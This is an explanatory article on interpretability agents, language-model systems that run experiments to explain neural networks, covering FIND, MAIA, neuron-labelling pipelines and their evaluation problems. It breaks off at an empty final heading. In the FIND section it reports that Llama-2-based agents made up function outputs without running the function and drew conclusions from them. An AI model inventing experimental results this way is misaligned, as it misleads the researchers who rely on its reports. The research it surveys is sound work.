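# Interpretability agents that design and run their own experiments

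## What these agents are and what they study

An interpretability agent is a system, built on a language model, that explains another neural network by running experiments on it. The agent forms a hypothesis about what part of the network does, designs and runs a test, and revises the hypothesis based on the result. Researchers first tried this in 2023 on small functions whose rules they already knew, and have since applied it to vision models and large language models. The language model that does the agent's reasoning is called the backbone model, and the network being studied is called the subject model.

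The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Engineers choose how a network learns but don't specify what it learns, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They have mostly done this by hand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), points out that this is slow because a researcher has to repeatedly form hypotheses, design experiments and refine conclusions, which makes human expertise the bottleneck.

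### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, which each layer updates in turn. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For example, in "Mary dropped the cup because she", a head might carry information about "Mary" to the position of "she". The MLP block works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. A neuron computes a single number, and a high number means that it responds strongly to the input. Any of these parts, whether a neuron, a head or a whole layer, is called a component.

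Very few neurons in language models respond to only one thing, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. The same neuron may respond to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when the model has enough dimensions for every concept.

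Researchers have therefore turned from single neurons to features. A feature is a direction in the activations, that is, a pattern spread over many neurons at once, that stands for some concept. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite the subject model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. For a vector of activations x, the encoder computes

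f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The SAE learns W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector f is much longer than x. Each entry in f gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec gives that feature's direction. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising the total size of f, so typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input.

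An SAE usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and none of them comes with a name. Somebody has to work out what each feature represents by looking at examples of what it responds to. A feature that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" might represent mathematics, and one that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" might represent spelling mistakes.

A circuit is the set of components, such as features, neurons or attention heads, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. The best-known example continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. An early attention head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C holds information about the first B. At the second B, a later head attends to the position holding that information and copies C forward as the prediction. In a small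 two-layer model, these two kinds of head are enough for the task. Larger models are messier, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

### Explaining a component in one pass

A one-shot pipeline uses a language model to name thousands of components. For each component, a program first runs a large dataset through the subject model and keeps the inputs that activate the component most strongly, called its exemplars. The language model then reads the exemplars and describes what they share. Most pipelines also score the description by how well it predicts the component's activations on further inputs, but they don't run new experiments, whatever the score.

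Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built an early system of this kind, MILAN, for vision models. MILAN took the 15 images that activated a neuron most and marked the regions responsible. The researchers had collected about 60,000 human descriptions of such image sets, and from these they trained one model to estimate how likely a person would be to describe the exemplars E with a phrase d, and another to estimate how common d was for neurons in general. MILAN then looked for the phrase with the highest value of

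log p(d | E) − log p(d),

with a reduced weight on the second term to keep the phrases fluent. Subtracting that term works against bland phrases that would suit almost any neuron. To test MILAN, the team compared its phrases with human ones and did not try to predict activations.

One of the neurons studied responded to patches of grass near animals, but not to grass without animals. Fifteen pictures of grass with animals cannot show that the neuron doesn't respond to grass alone, so someone also has to test the network on a picture of a field with no animals.

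In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) extended the method to text. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. The team ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the few excerpts that activated it most, with the activation at every token, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token in a set of excerpts. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, so a perfect prediction scored 1.

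OpenAI reported in its announcement, published under the same title, that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by people.

Researchers kept using the approach anyway, partly because SAEs offered better units to explain and partly because it is cheap. Paulo and colleagues (2024) applied it to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used their pipeline to explain 540 features for about $50, showing a model 40 exemplars per feature. Writing the explanations cost $5, and scoring them cost the rest.

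### Why the labels are only hypotheses

An explanation that fits a neuron's strongest activations may fail elsewhere. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing strings that fit each explanation, and only 64% of those strings activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated each neuron, and the explanations covered only half of them. The original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure, so they did not predict which explanations would hold up.

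A bad explanation can get a high score if the test excerpts don't include text that would expose its mistake. The original scoring used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring catches the mistake only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share p of all excerpts contains it, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p for small p. If p is one in a thousand, the scoring misses the mistake about 99.5% of the time.

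The other gap concerns cause, because a neuron can activate on years without the model using it for anything to do with years. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and swapped in the values that selected neurons had taken on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carried the year, the model should then answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labelled as responding to numbers did better, but still far worse than neurons picked by simple correlation with the right tokens.

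Part of the problem probably lies with the neurons rather than the explanations, since the team found no task where changing a single neuron changed the output. SAE features may be better units, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that their labels are also based entirely on activations and carry no information about how a feature affects what the model does.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that the text that activates a neuron may not show what the neuron does. A neuron that activates on full stops might be causing the model to capitalise the next word, or it might be counting sentences, and the exemplars look identical in both cases. It is also circular to have one language model write the explanation and another grade it. Kim and colleagues add that a low score could mean either that the explanation is bad or that the feature itself has no coherent meaning.

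### The experimental loop

The same announcement expressed the hope that models would one day form, test and revise hypotheses as a human researcher does. A few months later, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) presented such a system in *FIND* and called it an Automated Interpretability Agent. In their account, earlier one-shot pipelines caption input-output pairs that somebody else selected, whereas the agent picks its own inputs, observes the outputs and updates its hypothesis until it can describe what it is studying.

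An example feature from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, shows why this might help. It activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A one-shot label could easily be too broad ("the word stop") or too narrow ("stop after don't"), and the usual scoring tends to penalize the broad one too little. An agent that started from the broad label might write "Please stop the car" and "I don't stop for lunch", and find that only the second activates the feature. It could then hypothesize that "don't" matters, try "She won't stop" (active), "She will stop" (inactive) and "I don't sleep" (inactive), and settle on "stop" after a negative contraction. These five sentences would rule out both bad labels. The agent would still not have tried "cannot stop" or "never stop", and whether it did would depend on the backbone model.

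Designers often write the loop into the agent's instructions. In each round, the agent that Haklay and colleagues built to study circuits analyses the previous results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests the next experiments with a reason for each. It finishes when it gives a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. These experiments give better evidence than a fixed set of exemplars can, but, as Kim and colleagues object, a language model still makes the final judgement, and its errors may go unnoticed.

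### The kinds of experiment

The simplest experiment is to make or edit an input. If a neuron in a vision model responds to photographs of dogs on beaches, an agent can generate images of a dog in a kitchen and an empty beach and compare the neuron's activations. MAIA, a 2024 agent for vision models, had image generation and editing among its tools. An agent can also send prompts to the subject model and read its replies without using activations. Tools that work this way are called black-box tools. The remaining experiments all need white-box tools, which read or change the model's internals.

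Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value. For example, an agent that suspects one attention head tracks open brackets can ablate that head and have the model complete some code. If the model stops closing brackets but otherwise writes as before, the head was necessary for closing them. A null result is harder to interpret, because models often have redundant pathways and another head may also track brackets.

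In activation patching, a more specific method, the experimenter replaces a component's activation with the value it took on a different input and measures how the output changes. For example, an agent could run the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" but give one attention head the output it had on "The Colosseum is in the city of". If this shifts the model's output from "Paris" towards "Rome", the head carries information about the landmark or the city. Telling which would take another pair of prompts, perhaps about two landmarks in Paris. The causal effect is usually measured as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M could be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome".

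Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. If h is the original activation and v the direction, the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength. An agent that has labelled a feature "formal tone" could add that feature's direction while the model writes a note to a friend. If the note opens with "Dear Sir or Madam", the result supports the label, but the model may not normally produce formality this way. Barez and colleagues caution that steering can affect several features at once or work through a pathway the model would not otherwise use.

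### How much the agent decides

Systems called agents differ a good deal in how much they decide for themselves. The least autonomous are fixed workflows of prompted roles, in which language models do the reading and writing but the designers set the order of work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that passes work between a sub-agent that extracts SAE features and another that explains them. The coordinating agent's instructions forbid it to invent new tasks. Such a system can test hypotheses, but only by following the steps its designers set, so it barely counts as an interpretability agent if that term means a system that chooses its own experiments.

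Many agents choose from a fixed set of tools. The one that Haklay and colleagues built can request activation patching, a head's attention pattern, a list of token positions, or the "logit lens", which shows what the model would predict if its computation ended at an earlier layer. The agent picks a tool and writes the prompts to use it on, and a separate program carries out the request. The agent cannot run an experiment that its tools don't support.

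An agent that writes its own code works in a programming environment with the subject model loaded, and can build a new measurement if the existing ones do not answer the question. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) shows this way of working in a neighbouring field. A coding agent rewrites a Python program, automatic tests score each version, and the agent tries again. The product is a readable statistical model for tables of data, not an explanation of a neural network. When an agent writes its own experiments, a bug in the new code can look just like a discovery about the subject model, and the agent or whoever reads its report has to tell the two apart.

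## 2023: agents tested on functions whose rules were known

Nobody knows the correct description of a neuron in a real network, so researchers can't check an agent's explanation against it. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore tested their Automated Interpretability Agent on functions they had built themselves, so they knew each function's rule and could mark the agent's answers right or wrong. Their benchmark, FIND (Function INterpretation and Description), contains 2,275 functions, each in its own Python script. The agent can run a script on any input but can't read the code. Earlier tests of this kind were much smaller. OpenAI's neuron study, for example, had used 19 artificial puzzles.

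### The functions

FIND has 1,000 numeric functions, which take a number and return a number. Most are standard formulas, such as a straight line, a sine wave or |x|, with randomly chosen parameters. Another 1,000 functions perform operations on strings of text, such as reversing a word or replacing every "a" with "b".

The other 275 functions imitate parts of a language model. Vicuna-13B, a small open language model, plays each of them by following an instruction that the agent can't see. In 200 cases it plays a neuron that responds to a concept, which the team calls an entity, such as Greek mythology or plants. Vicuna has to answer 1 if a word relates to the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the function returns

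s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the two answers. The remaining 75 functions are relations, which map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital or a gemstone to its colour.

The team then made many of the functions harder to work out, in ways that resemble what researchers have found in real networks:

- **Noise.** About 15% of the numeric functions add a random amount to the output.
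- **Composition.** Some functions combine two simpler ones. One string function moves the last letter forward by one and then reverses the word, so "apple" becomes "applf" and then "flppa". Sixty of the entity functions respond to either of two concepts, such as winter sports or botany, much as a polysemantic neuron does.
- **Corruption.** Some functions break their own rule on part of their domain. A numeric function might return values close to its overall average between 40 and 55, and a country-to-capital function might return "undefined" for South America. Fifty of the 75 relations have an exception like this.
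- **Approximation.** For 15% of the numeric functions, a small neural network trained to imitate the formula takes the formula's place.

The answer key is less exact for the functions that Vicuna carries out. On average, an entity function returned 0.85 for words that people had linked to its concept and 0.08 for words linked to other concepts. But the "hiking" function averaged only 0.38 on hiking words, and the "art" function averaged 0.46 on words chosen at random. An agent could score lower for accurately describing what these two functions do.

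### Scoring

For a numeric function f, the agent had to write code g that reproduced it. The team measured the normalised error

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

for x between −128 and 128, and counted the answer as correct if the error was below 0.1. For string functions, it checked whether the agent's code gave exactly the same output as the real function on ten test inputs.

Descriptions in words needed another method. A judge model read the agent's description and three examples, one from the function itself and two from other functions of the same type, and had to pick the example that fitted the description. If the description was "gives the capital of a country", the judge should prefer Germany → Berlin to Germany → Europe or ruby → red. Each function had ten three-way choices, so guessing would score about one third.

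The judge was another copy of Vicuna-13B, which the team had trained for the task. Given the true descriptions, it picked the right example more than 95% of the time for strings, entities and relations alike. On a sample of entities and relations, its scores for the agent's descriptions correlated with human judges' scores at about 0.9.

Both kinds of scoring penalise local mistakes only lightly. If the function is |x| with a corrupted stretch 20 units long, an agent that missed the stretch and answered |x| would have a normalised error of at most about 0.05, and would pass. For a relation with an exception, only two of the ten choices involve the exception, so a description that omits it can still score 0.8.

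### Two investigations

The agent's instructions were to test a wide range of inputs before writing its description. They also included warnings about the possible complications, such as a numeric function behaving differently in some interval. The agent's only tool was a command that ran the function on whatever inputs it chose.

In one run with GPT-4 as the backbone model, the hidden concept was road transport. The agent started with six everyday words. "Car" scored 0.98, while "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree" and "house" all scored below 0.002. It then tried "bicycle" (0.41), "airplane" (0.001) and four words for emotions, which scored almost nothing.

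The agent then tested the hypothesis that the function responded to transport. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" 0.0004, while "walking", "running" and "swimming" all scored near zero. These results ruled out boats and movement in general, so the agent narrowed its hypothesis to ground transport. Its last round included "motorcycle" (0.95), "scooter" (0.54), "helicopter" (0.001) and "submarine" (0.001). It concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles.

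This is nearly right, but a train is also a ground transportation vehicle, and "train" had scored only 0.13. The agent didn't follow up on that result, which separates road transport from ground transport in general. It also never tried words like "motorway" or "traffic", so it had no grounds for limiting the description to vehicles.

The second run used a numeric function,

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2,

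which is a smooth step down from 9.7 to 0.7, centred on x = 5.7. The agent tried values across the whole range and found 9.7 on the left and 0.7 on the right. It then sensibly tested every whole number from −50 to 50 to find the drop. The function returned 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7, which locates the drop almost exactly. Yet the agent reported that the function fell between −6 and 0.

The experiment was good, but the agent misread the result. The scoring would not have revealed the mistake, because the misplaced drop affects only a small part of the range. The agent's code has a normalised error of about 0.04, which counts as a success.

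### What the agents got right

GPT-4 performed best of the four backbone models. Its code was correct for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions scored 0.82 on strings, 0.56 on entities and 0.78 on relations. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

The two string results come from the same functions, and the gap between 0.23 and 0.82 is mostly due to the different tests. A description like "reverses the word and changes a letter" is usually enough to pick the right example out of three, but not enough to write the program.

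The weakest agents, built on Meta's open model Llama-2, averaged 1.4 exchanges with a function before answering, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4, and they often made up the function's outputs. In one run on a function that responded to journalism, Llama-2 reported scores of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "car" without calling the function, then concluded from those scores that the function was selective for physical objects.

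### Agents against a one-shot method

The team also tested a one-shot method modelled on MILAN, the earlier captioning system for vision models. The language model saw the function's outputs for ten fixed inputs and wrote a description. In a third condition, an agent started with the same ten inputs and could then run its own experiments. The team compared these methods only on entities and relations. The scores below are from the three-way test, where chance is 0.33.

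| Backbone model | Entities: agent alone | Entities: one-shot | Entities: agent with exemplars | Relations: agent alone | Relations: one-shot | Relations: agent with exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-13b | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

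Schwettmann and colleagues write in their introduction that the agents outperform non-interactive methods. Gordon (2024) repeats the claim in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, MIT's own account of the work. But on entities, the one-shot method beat the agent with every backbone model, scoring 0.89 to the agent's 0.56 with GPT-4. On relations, the GPT-4 agent was slightly ahead, but the GPT-3.5 agent was far behind. The claim could refer to the agent that started from exemplars, although with GPT-4 that agent only tied with the one-shot method on entities.

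The comparison also favors the one-shot method. Its ten fixed inputs always included two words that the function responded to, along with eight distractors, whereas the agent working alone had to find such words itself. If the concept is arachnids, high scores for two spider-related words are almost enough to identify it.

However, exemplars are easy to get for a real neuron, so there is usually no reason to make an agent start without them. The more useful comparison is therefore between the one-shot method and the agent that started from the same exemplars, because they differ only in whether the model could go on to experiment. With GPT-4, experimenting did not change the score on entities (0.89 in both cases) but raised it on relations from 0.74 to 0.92.

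The scoring may explain part of this difference. The wrong options in the three-way test came from randomly chosen functions, so a rough idea of the concept was usually enough, and refining "transport" into "road transport" would rarely improve an agent's score. For a relation, however, two examples can fit more than one rule. Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", so an agent would need another input, such as Australia, to decide between them.

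### Narrow search and missed exceptions

The team thought the agents' main problem was that they did not search widely enough. They tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". This worked for road transport because "car" was among the first six words. It doesn't work for concepts like The New York Times or arachnids, where every common word scores close to zero and the agent learns little from each attempt. Exemplars solve this problem, and they raised GPT-3.5's score on entities from 0.39 to 0.88, almost level with GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 could evidently recognise a concept once it had a relevant word to start from.

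The agents also missed local exceptions, although their instructions asked them to look for these. In almost all cases, they failed to find the corrupted part of a relation. For example, they described "capital of a country, except in South America" as "capital of a country". Tamar Rott Shaham, who led the study with Schwettmann, told Gordon that the likely cause was too little sampling in the irregular regions.

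Arithmetic partly supports this. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so an agent that tested ten countries at random would miss all of them about half the time. But another version of the function had its exception in Asia, which has about a quarter of all countries, so ten random tests would miss it only about one time in twenty. If agents missed nearly all the exceptions, they were probably testing very few inputs or ignoring unexpected results, as the GPT-4 agent did with "train".

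Later experiments suggest that agents also search narrowly because language models prefer tests they expect to confirm their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a classic psychology task. The model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to find the hidden rule by proposing other triples and being told whether they fit. A model that guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 will get a yes whether the rule is that or "any increasing numbers". The eleven models tested often chose such tests, and those that did so less tended to succeed more often. Asking the models to consider opposites or alternatives helped. Among those that reasoned at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%.

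*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used concepts instead of numbers, which makes the task similar to FIND's entity functions. A model might be given "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to work out that the category is animals. Its first guess is usually too narrow, perhaps "vertebrates". Testing more vertebrates can't reveal the mistake, so the model has to try something outside its guess, such as a beetle. The best of the twelve models found the category in 75% of games, and models that mostly ran confirming tests did much worse (a correlation of −0.78 with success).

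This doesn't explain the missed exceptions, though. "Capital of a country" is too broad a description of a function that fails in South America, so a confirming test can expose the mistake if the agent happens to try a South American country such as Peru. Bertolazzi and colleagues explain that which kind of test is useful depends on whether the current hypothesis is too narrow or too broad. An agent can't know which in advance, so it needs to test some inputs that its hypothesis excludes and spread its tests widely over the inputs it includes.

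### Later tests with known answers

FIND left it unclear how much an agent gains from choosing its own experiments rather than having more data. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* by giving GPT-4o three kinds of hidden system to work out: short programs that process lists, rules for generating strings of symbols, and an equation from economics. With only random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, even if it got a hundred, but it kept improving when it could also choose its own queries.

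The researchers then gave GPT-4o the queries and answers from one run as fixed data. It did worse than when it had chosen the same queries itself. The researchers take this to mean that a model, like a person, benefits from testing its own beliefs. But the fixed data left out the written analysis that had accompanied each query, so the advantage may come from reasoning in stages rather than from choosing the queries.

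In a more demanding test, the gains from experimenting were small. In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), models tried to reconstruct hidden programs that play games such as poker. The models could watch the program play, and in one condition they could also write opponents designed to provoke revealing moves. The researchers measured how far the reconstructed program's moves were from the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Writing opponents reduced this distance by 0.052 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and 0.013 for GPT-5, and made almost no difference on average for two smaller models. The models that only watched also saw new games each round and could revise their programs, so the comparison isolates the value of choosing the experiment.

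Writing exact code for a hidden function also remained hard. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,114 Python functions. Each model started with ten examples, could see up to 30 in total, and could twice submit its code to a tool that searched for counterexamples. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest success rate, 52.7%, while GPT-4o reached 28.7%.

More recent models attempt much larger problems. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents have to rebuild a hidden electronic circuit by experimenting on its pins. Claude Opus 5.5 fully succeeded in 14 of 36 trials and GPT-6 Astra in 12, while four other models never did. GPT-6 Astra typically made about 60 tool calls to probe a circuit, whereas GPT-4 had about four exchanges with a FIND function. Long searches are evidently less difficult for agents than they were in 2023, but these agents still failed in most trials.

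Each of these systems is a black box that follows a definite rule, but a real neuron may not follow one. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore describe FIND as a test of abilities that an interpretability agent needs but that would not be enough to explain real models. The agent also could not look inside a FIND function or change how it worked. By January 2024, according to Gordon, the team was building a toolkit that would let agents run more precise experiments on neural networks, with both black-box and white-box access.

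## 2024: an agent that runs experiments on vision models

In April 2024, much of the team behind FIND moved from artificial functions to real neural networks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presented MAIA, an agent for studying networks that process images. It is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. Unlike the agents in FIND, MAIA can search a collection of photographs, generate and edit images, and see which parts of an image a neuron responds to.

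### How MAIA works

MAIA starts with a written task, such as describing what a particular neuron responds to, and a manual for a small library of Python functions. It writes a short program that uses the library, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the resulting numbers and images. MAIA then updates its hypotheses and writes another program, repeating this until it is confident enough to answer.

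The library has two parts. The first, called System, gives access to a single component of the subject model, such as unit 122 in layer 4 of an image classifier. MAIA passes it a list of images. For each image, System returns the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the region that caused that activation. The library has no functions for changing the neuron's activations, so MAIA's experiments change only the images.

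The second part, Tools, contains functions for running experiments. One function searches the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for the 15 images that most activate the neuron. MAIA often starts with this one. Another generates images from a written prompt using the image generator Stable Diffusion. A third generates an image and edits it with the model InstructPix2Pix, following an instruction such as "replace the dog with a lion", so that MAIA can compare the neuron's activation before and after the edit.

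MAIA can also use a second copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions of some images, or to summarise what they have in common. This copy is not shown the earlier experiments or the current hypotheses. The team added it because an agent working from the hypothesis that a neuron responds to dogs may be too quick to identify dogs in the results. MAIA chooses which results to save in a log for later rounds, and it loses access to the rest.

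MAIA's instructions are to propose several hypotheses at a time, including unrelated concepts and both broad and narrow versions of the same concept, and to test them all before answering. Its answer must be specific ("dogs running on the grass" rather than just "dog") and complete, so if a neuron responds to several concepts, MAIA should list them all, joined by "OR".

### From exemplars to a label

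*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news report from the team's own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA first retrieved the neuron's exemplars, which showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of their chins and necks. It then listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as things the neuron might respond to. MAIA couldn't tell which from the exemplars alone, because a portrait of someone in a tie nearly always includes a chin and an expression too.

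MAIA therefore made images to test each idea separately. In one experiment, it generated a face and then added a bow tie, which raised the neuron's activation. The edit was meant to change nothing else, so the increase suggested that the neuron was responding to the tie.

A single edit doesn't rule out that the neuron responds to formal dress in general, or only to ties on adults. Rott Shaham and colleagues illustrate a bow-tie investigation in which MAIA generates a bow tie on a pet and another on a child. A strong response to both would suggest that the neuron responds to bow ties even without a man in a suit. MAIA can also replace a bow tie with a plain shirt, which should lower the activation if the tie was the cause. If the results of all these tests agree, "bow ties" is a much safer label than it would have been after the exemplars alone.

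Some of MAIA's tests use images that no photograph collection is likely to contain. For one neuron, it added antelope horns to an image of a horse, so that the horns appeared without the rest of the antelope.

### Tests on 300 real neurons

The team tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. ResNet-152 learned to classify photographs, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINO learned from images without labels. More of the neurons came from late layers than from early ones.

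Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of the same neurons, with one person per neuron. They got MAIA's instructions and library and wrote their own programs. A neuron typically took them seven rounds of experiments, but one took 39. The team also ran MILAN, the one-shot captioning system from 2022.

With no correct labels to compare against, the team measured how well each label predicted the neuron's response to new images. The test had four steps:

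1. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For the label "intricate masks", the first group might include "a Venetian mask" and the second "a red bus".
2. The team pooled the prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the human experts, which made 42 per neuron.
3. A new copy of GPT-4 saw one label at a time and picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst.
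4. The image generator DALL-E 3 produced the pictures, and the team recorded the neuron's average activation on each group.

If a label is good, the neuron should activate strongly on the matching ("positive") images and weakly on the unrelated ("neutral") ones. Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one method's label mentions only trains. If another method has found that it responds to dogs, GPT-4 may pick a dog picture as neutral for the first label, and the neuron will respond to it. But if every method has missed this, the pool probably won't contain any dogs, so the test can't reveal the mistake.

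The table gives the average activation on positive images, then on neutral ones. It includes CLIP-Dissect, another one-shot method, which chooses a label by using CLIP to match images with words.

| Source of the labels | ResNet-152 | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 2.79 / 1.74 | 1.03 / −0.32 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 3.36 / 1.55 | 0.46 / −0.20 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 1.93 / −0.22 |
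| Human experts | 4.15 / 1.34 | 3.29 / 1.89 | 2.75 / −0.55 |

The DINO column averages the layer results, weighted by the number of neurons in each layer, because some of the overall averages in the paper don't match its layer-by-layer results. The paper's overall average for human experts is 1.97, almost the same as MAIA's 1.93, but the experts are well ahead in the layer results.

MAIA's labels beat MILAN's on all three models, but they clearly beat those of CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, only on DINO. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, MAIA and CLIP-Dissect had almost the same positive activations, and CLIP-Dissect had a slightly larger gap between positive and neutral images (2.23 against 2.17 on ResNet-152, and 1.81 against 1.66 on CLIP). MAIA had the slightly larger gap after each neuron's activations were divided by their 95th percentile, which keeps neurons with large values from dominating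 the average.

The results also differed greatly between layers, which the averages don't show. In the last group of ResNet-152's layers, images that fitted MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 7.10, compared with 1.74 for neutral images. In an early group, the figures were 0.78 and 0.69, so the labels predicted almost nothing. The human experts did no better there, and images that fitted their labels produced lower activations on average than their neutral images. Early neurons often respond to features such as edges and textures, which are probably harder to describe in words and to request from an image generator.

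### How useful the labels are to people

In another experiment, the team showed people a neuron's label and four sets of four photographs. One set strongly activated the neuron, and the other three were random. The participants had to pick the right set, so guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The team tested 25 neurons per model, and ten participants answered each question.

| Subject model | MILAN's labels | MAIA's labels | Experts' labels |
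|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

This test used real photographs, which avoids any oddities in DALL-E's pictures. MAIA again beat MILAN on every model, but the experts beat MAIA on all of them. Rott Shaham and colleagues call MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of experts, which seems somewhat generous given these results, especially for DINO.

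Both tests measure only what activates a neuron. Atkinson and Feucht object that researchers should also intervene on the neuron to test an explanation. The team correctly describes MAIA's image edits as causal interventions, but the edits show what causes the neuron to activate without showing what effects it has.

### Synthetic neurons with known answers

As with FIND, the team wanted some cases with known answers, so it built 85 synthetic neurons from two existing vision tools, one that detects objects matching a written phrase and one that outlines them. If the phrase is "stripes", the synthetic neuron highlights any stripes in an image and returns the detector's confidence as its activation. MAIA can study it with the same library it uses for a real neuron.

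Some of these neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes or paws. Others imitate polysemantic neurons by responding to either of two concepts, such as trucks or trains. The rest are conditional and respond to one concept only if another is also in the picture, such as a dog only when there is a leash. Conditional neurons should be a good test of an agent's ability to experiment. Every exemplar for this neuron will show a dog with a leash, which suggests the wrong label, "dogs", and the agent has to try a picture of a dog without a leash to find the condition.

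The team took the concepts for its synthetic neurons from the human descriptions collected for MILAN, so they resemble what people have reported in real networks. But the team could use only concepts that the detector recognises reliably, which excluded edges, for example, and the spoke-like pattern that bicycle wheels share with some flowers. The synthetic neurons are therefore probably easier to describe than many real ones.

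The team recruited judges on Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk, to compare the descriptions. Each judge saw the correct label, such as "tail", and two descriptions, such as "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals", and picked the one that matched the label better. Judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human experts' 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time.

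The 53% doesn't show that MAIA is better than people. The experts labelled only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, or about 21, and ten judges made each comparison. That gives roughly 210 judgements, for which the standard error is

√(0.53 × 0.47 / 210) ≈ 0.034,

so the result is well within what coin tosses would produce. The paper gives a margin of error of 0.001, which looks far too small. MAIA's lead over MILAN is much more secure.

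These percentages are also relative, so a description can win just because the other one is worse. The team doesn't report how often MAIA's descriptions were correct, or give separate results for the conditional neurons, where experiments should have helped most.

### How much the tools matter

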